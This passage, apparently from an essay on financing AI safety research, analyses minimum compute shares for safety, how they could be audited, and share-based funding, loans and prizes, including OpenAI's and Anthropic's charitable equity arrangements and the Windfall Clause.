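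| Gan's constant plan | 14.8% | 1.36 |
| A third of the research budget | 18.3% | 1.46 |
| AI Futures Project minimum | 25% | 1.62 |

Increasing safety's share fivefold speeds up learning by only 62 percent, so much of the benefit of the AI Futures Project's proposal would come from slowing capability research. Gan tests a similar rule, with 25 percent for safety and 7.7 percent for capability research, which delays progress by up to a year. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 58.6 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for a safety minimum that takes compute only from customers.

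But a slower pace helps only if the extra time produces useful safety research. If that research achieved nothing, the rule with both shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live with each dangerous model for longer. The minimum that customers pay for would leave the risk unchanged.

A government could instead limit the risk, for example to 1 percent a month for each company. The AI Futures Project considers this better than fixed shares if regulators can do it well. Fixed shares keep the delay predictable but let the risk vary with how well safety research works. Under a risk limit, the delay varies instead. In Gan's scenario, such a limit delays progress by 12 months with normal safety research, 25 months if the research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A company in a race could hardly promise to accept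 such delays, so fixed shares are the more realistic commitment.

Neither proposal is specifically about success-dependent research. Bengio and colleagues include work on bias, on misuse of today's systems and on making models more reliable. A company could spend a third of its budget on these and do nothing about systems much stronger than its own. Its board would still need the portfolio rule, or something like it, to divide the safety budget.

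### How could anyone check a minimum share?

The amount of compute that serves customers would be the easiest to check. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether chips are training a model or running one. An auditor would still have to check that the customers were real. As the AI Futures Project points out, a developer could pay an outside company to generate training data with the developer's models and then buy the data back. The group would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

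Safety research is harder to check because much of it also improves capability. The AI Futures Project would require developers to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions, instead of asking auditors to separate safety work from capability work. A company that used this compute for capability research would fund the work alone and share the results with every competitor.

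Publication removes one reason to cheat, but it doesn't ensure that the research is good. A developer could meet a 25 percent minimum by running huge versions of routine experiments and publishing everything. It might also avoid testing safety methods on its best models, because publication would reveal how it built them. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold such details, but each exception gives the company a chance to hide useful capability research. Alternatively, the project suggests letting companies keep their safety work private while auditors check it and estimate how much it helps capability.

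The call to set aside a third of research budgets includes no way to check whether companies comply. Suppose a company already spends 12 percent of its research budget on making products reliable, 9 percent on preventing misuse and 6 percent on testing. If all of that counts, it has reached 27 percent without changing anything, and it could probably reach a third by relabelling security work. Auditors could measure how much of the spending is new by comparing it with spending in the year before the company made its commitment, using the same definitions for both.

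Under a plan like Gan's, in which safety's share falls once AI reaches a certain level, a developer that wanted its chips back would have a reason to exaggerate its progress. Developers usually have a reason to hide dangerous capabilities from regulators, so outside testers would have to watch for both exaggeration and concealment.

Any minimum also depends on what counts as the developer's compute. If a developer with 100 units of compute moves 20 of them to a partner that does capability research on its behalf, a 25 percent minimum falls from 25 units to 20. The rule should cover chips that others run for the developer as well as those it owns or rents.

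Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project would start with a trial minimum of about 5 percent, so little would go wrong if companies spent all of it on capability research. Regulators and auditors could use the trial to improve the publication rules, and raise the minimum towards 25 percent only if the trial was producing real safety progress. A single company could run the same trial without waiting for a law. It would need to let outsiders see its compute records and keep a separate count of the work it funded only because it expected to succeed.

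## Can it be paid for with money that depends on success?

A reserved share costs a company money even in the futures where it fails and has no use for the research. It might seem that the company could avoid this by paying researchers in shares that will be worthless unless it succeeds. Let S be the value of those shares after success. With probability p the owners come out V − S ahead, and otherwise they neither gain nor lose. The expected value is:

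p(V − S)

This is positive whenever V is greater than S, whatever p is, so a company with a 1 percent chance of success would apply the same test as one with a 90 percent chance.

But somebody has to accept the shares. A supplier who wants $100 million will take only shares that would sell for $100 million today. If investors think the company has a 20 percent chance of success, those shares must be worth $500 million after success, ignoring discounting. In general:

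S = cost / market's chance of success

The basic rule therefore still applies, but with the market's estimate of p, the chance of success, in place of the company's own, so V times the market's estimate must be greater than the cost. The table shows this for a company that puts its chance of success at 20 percent and pays for a $100 million project in shares.

| Market's chance of success | Value of the shares after success | Expected cost, on the company's own estimate |
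|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $200 million |
| 20% | $500 million | $100 million |
| 40% | $250 million | $50 million |

In the first row, the company is more confident than the market, so its shares are an expensive way to pay. If V is $750 million, the research has an expected value of $150 million. The company should pay for it in cash but not in shares. In the last row, the shares are a cheap way to pay. But the company could sell them for cash at the same price and spend the money on anything, so their cheapness is not a reason to choose this research over other spending.

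Real shares also keep some value if the company never builds transformative AI. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Suppose a share will be worth $300 if Anthropic succeeds and $36 if it doesn't, for an average of about $89 when p is 20 percent. Shares that sell for $100 million today will then cost the owners about $338 million after success and $41 million after failure, while cash would cost them $100 million either way.

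Paying in shares therefore saves the owners $59 million if the company fails and costs them an extra $238 million if it succeeds. State prices determine who should want that trade. The extra $238 million counts for only about $24 million to the founder in the earlier example, who becomes ten times richer after success. A shareholder with 1 percent of their savings in the company gains almost nothing from the protection against failure.

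Shares also help a company that is short of cash, but Anthropic had plenty before its listing. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion more from its share sales.

### What have the companies promised?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set aside shares for charitable purposes, though mostly not for particular research projects. The table compares their arrangements with a 2020 proposal, the Windfall Clause.

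| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Who controls the money | Does it bind? | When it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Nothing further | The Foundation's board | Yes, the Foundation owns them | Now |
| OpenAI Foundation's warrant | Share price rises more than tenfold | The Foundation's board | Yes | 2040 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares at the start, more as the company's value rises | Anthropic, which owns the fund | Not for the later shares | When Anthropic chooses |
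| Anthropic staff donations | Staff pledge shares and Anthropic adds more | Staff decide how much to pledge | More certain than the founders' pledges | From spring 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Each founder decides to give | Each founder | No | No set date |
| Windfall Clause | Profits that only a transformative breakthrough could bring | Whoever the agreement names | Yes, if a company signs a contract | After the profits arrive |

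The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, received 26 percent of the company in October 2025 (OpenAI, *Our structure*), a stake then worth about $130 billion. Its board chair, Bret Taylor, said the stake would be worth more the more OpenAI succeeded (reported in Nolan, 2025).

The Foundation also holds a *warrant*, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price. A warrant to buy 100 shares at $10 each is worth $100 if the share price is $11 when it expires, and $1,000 if the price is $20. The Foundation's warrant pays if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and pays more the further the price has risen. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that OpenAI hadn't explained how much equity was at stake. A later tax filing valued the Foundation's rights to more shares at $26.8 billion at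 the end of 2025, and its ordinary equity at $140.2 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

A tenfold rise is an imperfect measure of success. The original figures imply that OpenAI was worth $500 billion, so it would have to reach $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts its value in November at $1.25 trillion. Growth of a little over 10 percent a year would take that to $5 trillion by 2040. OpenAI might manage this without building transformative AI. It might also build transformative AI and miss the target because competition kept its profits low.

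The bigger problem is that the warrant pays too late. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, Toby Ord's median estimate, the warrant will pay two years after the research had to be ready. Because research takes time, the researchers would have needed the money years before that deadline.

The Foundation can already spend money from its ordinary stake, but has so far spent little of it. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor set out a plan to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. By December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That $1 billion is 0.6 percent of the $167 billion in the tax filing. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be over $8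 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. Model safety, including independent testing and basic research, is one part of one of its programmes, which also cover disease, jobs and community groups.

The people who decide on the grants also oversee the company. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter was due to sit on the company's board, and one more was to leave that board within a year. The Delaware attorney general's aims in reviewing the deal included nonprofit control of the company and priority for the nonprofit's safety mission (Delaware News, 2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI also describes a restructuring that leaves the nonprofit in control. Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, has said that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.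 The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), however, sees warning signs that the nonprofit's oversight is less independent than those agreements intended.

### Anthropic's shares and pledges

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to the Public Benefit Fund. For every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2 percent. If each rise is measured from the previous one and the board approves every addition, a tenfold rise would bring the fund to 15 percent of the company. The fund's shares would then be worth 30 times their starting value, ignoring dilution from new shares.

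Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. It suggests using the fund for large donations to nonprofits or for payments to groups of people, perhaps including workers whom AI harms. Late payment suits these uses well, because the company can't share large gains before it has made them. As of October, Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The fund and earlier pledges would together commit about 20 percent of the company's shares.

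According to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026), about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each share pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion of shares and that Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion, at $95 a share.

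Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares. When Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, Forbes estimated that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. At November's offer price, it was worth $112 billion. But Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. If the company succeeds, the pledges will be worth more, but the founders will also have more to gain by revoking them.

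The founders could keep the pledge without losing control. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling share votes. The founders can't freely sell their remaining shares for up to a year after the listing, but Faisal reports that each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. Together, they made nearly $2 billion before tax, enough for almost twenty projects the size of the $100 million example.

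### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a company couldn't earn without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. Of all these arrangements, this one comes closest to paying only after success.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law allows a company to promise away part of any extremely large future profits, partly because the promise probably won't cost much and could bring goodwill, attract staff and reduce political risk. Suppose a company promises 20 percent of its yearly profits above $1 trillion, and has a 1 percent chance of earning $2 trillion a year. It would owe $200 billion a year if it earned that much, but the expected cost is only $2 billion a year. If the chance rises to 25 percent, the expected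 cost rises to $50 billion, which shareholders would be far more likely to resist, so companies should sign while success still looks unlikely.

A company can also succeed before it makes a profit, because it may spend everything it earns on more chips. In November, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, although Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at only $3.9 billion. A charity that owns shares can sell some before the company makes a profit, but one that relies on a Windfall Clause has to wait. Like Anthropic's fund, the clause works better for sharing the gains than for funding research that must be ready beforehand.

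### Investing for the futures where money is most needed

*Mission hedging* means investing so that money grows most in the futures where it can do the most good, even if the average return is no higher. Suppose a charity has $100 million, AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly, and a dollar does three times as much good if AI advances fast. An ordinary fund would turn the money into $125 million in both futures. AI shares would turn it into $200 million in the fast future and $50 million in the slow one, which also averages $125 million.

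If each dollar in the fast future counts as three, the ordinary fund does $250 million worth of good on average and the AI shares do $325 million. If the good done grows with the logarithm of spending, the charity should put five sixths of its money into AI shares, so that it has three times as much in the fast future as in the slow one.

The advantage disappears if a dollar does no more good in the fast future. AI agents may do much of the research cheaply by then, and newly rich donors may have more money than researchers can use. Share prices may also rise too late. If investors recognise only a year ahead that success is coming, the charity can't use its gains to pay for a three-year project.

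The charity also has to own shares in the right companies. Suppose one of five equally matched developers will win, and the charity funds published research that any winner could use. If it holds shares in only one developer, it will probably be short of money in four of the five cases, so it should hold shares in all five. Holding shares in a single company makes sense only if no other company could use the research.

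The OpenAI Foundation has nearly all its wealth in OpenAI, so it could be much poorer if a rival overtook OpenAI, even though the world might still need the safety research the foundation funds. Its right to appoint OpenAI's directors comes from special voting rights rather than its 26 percent stake, so it could sell some shares and invest more widely without giving up that right.

### Can researchers study the companies that fund them?

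If donors hold most of their wealth in AI shares, funding for outside safety research will depend on the share prices of the companies it studies. Faisal estimates that Anthropic's charitable pool, excluding the founders' pledges, was worth $144 billion when the share price was $87.64. It was worth $156 billion when the price was near $95. A safety finding that lowered the share price by 1 percent would reduce the pool by about $1.4 billion. Researchers hoping for grants from the pool would have a reason to soften such a finding, even if no donor asked them to.

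Funding could also shrink when people need the research most. Suppose a nonprofit spends $20 million a year, and 80 percent of that comes from donors who give in proportion to the value of their Anthropic shares. If the share price halves, the nonprofit's budget falls to $12 million. That may be acceptable if the price fell because AI progress had slowed, but it's much worse if the price fell because the company had lost control of a model or a less careful rival had overtaken it.

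Donors can reduce both problems by selling some shares early, paying several years of a grant in advance, and letting people without shares choose who gets the grant. They would miss any later rise in the price of the shares they sold, but that is usually worth it for research that has to finish before success.

### Would loans or prizes help?

A shareholder who doesn't want to sell could borrow against the shares and pay researchers now. At 9 percent interest, a $100 million loan grows to $168 million over six years. If the shareholder has to repay it whatever happens, the shareholder again pays for the research even if the company fails. If the shareholder has to repay only after success, a lender who thinks the chance of success is 20 percent will want about $840 million, which is five times as much, just as it was when the company paid in shares.

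Loans are most useful to holders whose stakes are far larger than the research costs. Anthropic's fund, worth about $74 billion in late November, is large enough to pay for research with a loan instead of waiting for success. Even if its shares lost 99 percent of their value, the remaining $740 million would be more than enough to repay the $168 million.

Prizes could help a developer that can't judge which research will work. The developer could promise now to give shares to any team whose method it uses when it builds transformative AI. Suppose a team must spend $20 million on its research, and the developer has a 20 percent chance of building transformative AI and, if it does, a 25 percent chance of using the team's method. The team then has a 5 percent chance of winning, so the prize must be worth $400 million for the team to break even. The expected cost to the developer is $20 million,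 the same as a grant. But a team that knew its chance of winning was only 1 percent would not compete for the prize, though it might still apply for a grant.

Few research groups can spend $20 million on a 5 percent chance of being paid years later. Most others would need investors, or a grant for part of the cost and a smaller prize. The developer would also have a reason to deny using a method if admitting it meant owing somebody $400 million. It could make the promise more believable by giving the shares to an outside trustee now and letting independent judges decide who had won.

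A prize that depends on the developer's success also rewards the wrong behaviour when a team's most valuable finding is a warning. If the team shows that a system is too dangerous to build, that might stop the developer from succeeding, and the team would win nothing. The developer should therefore pay cash for such findings as soon as the judges confirm them.
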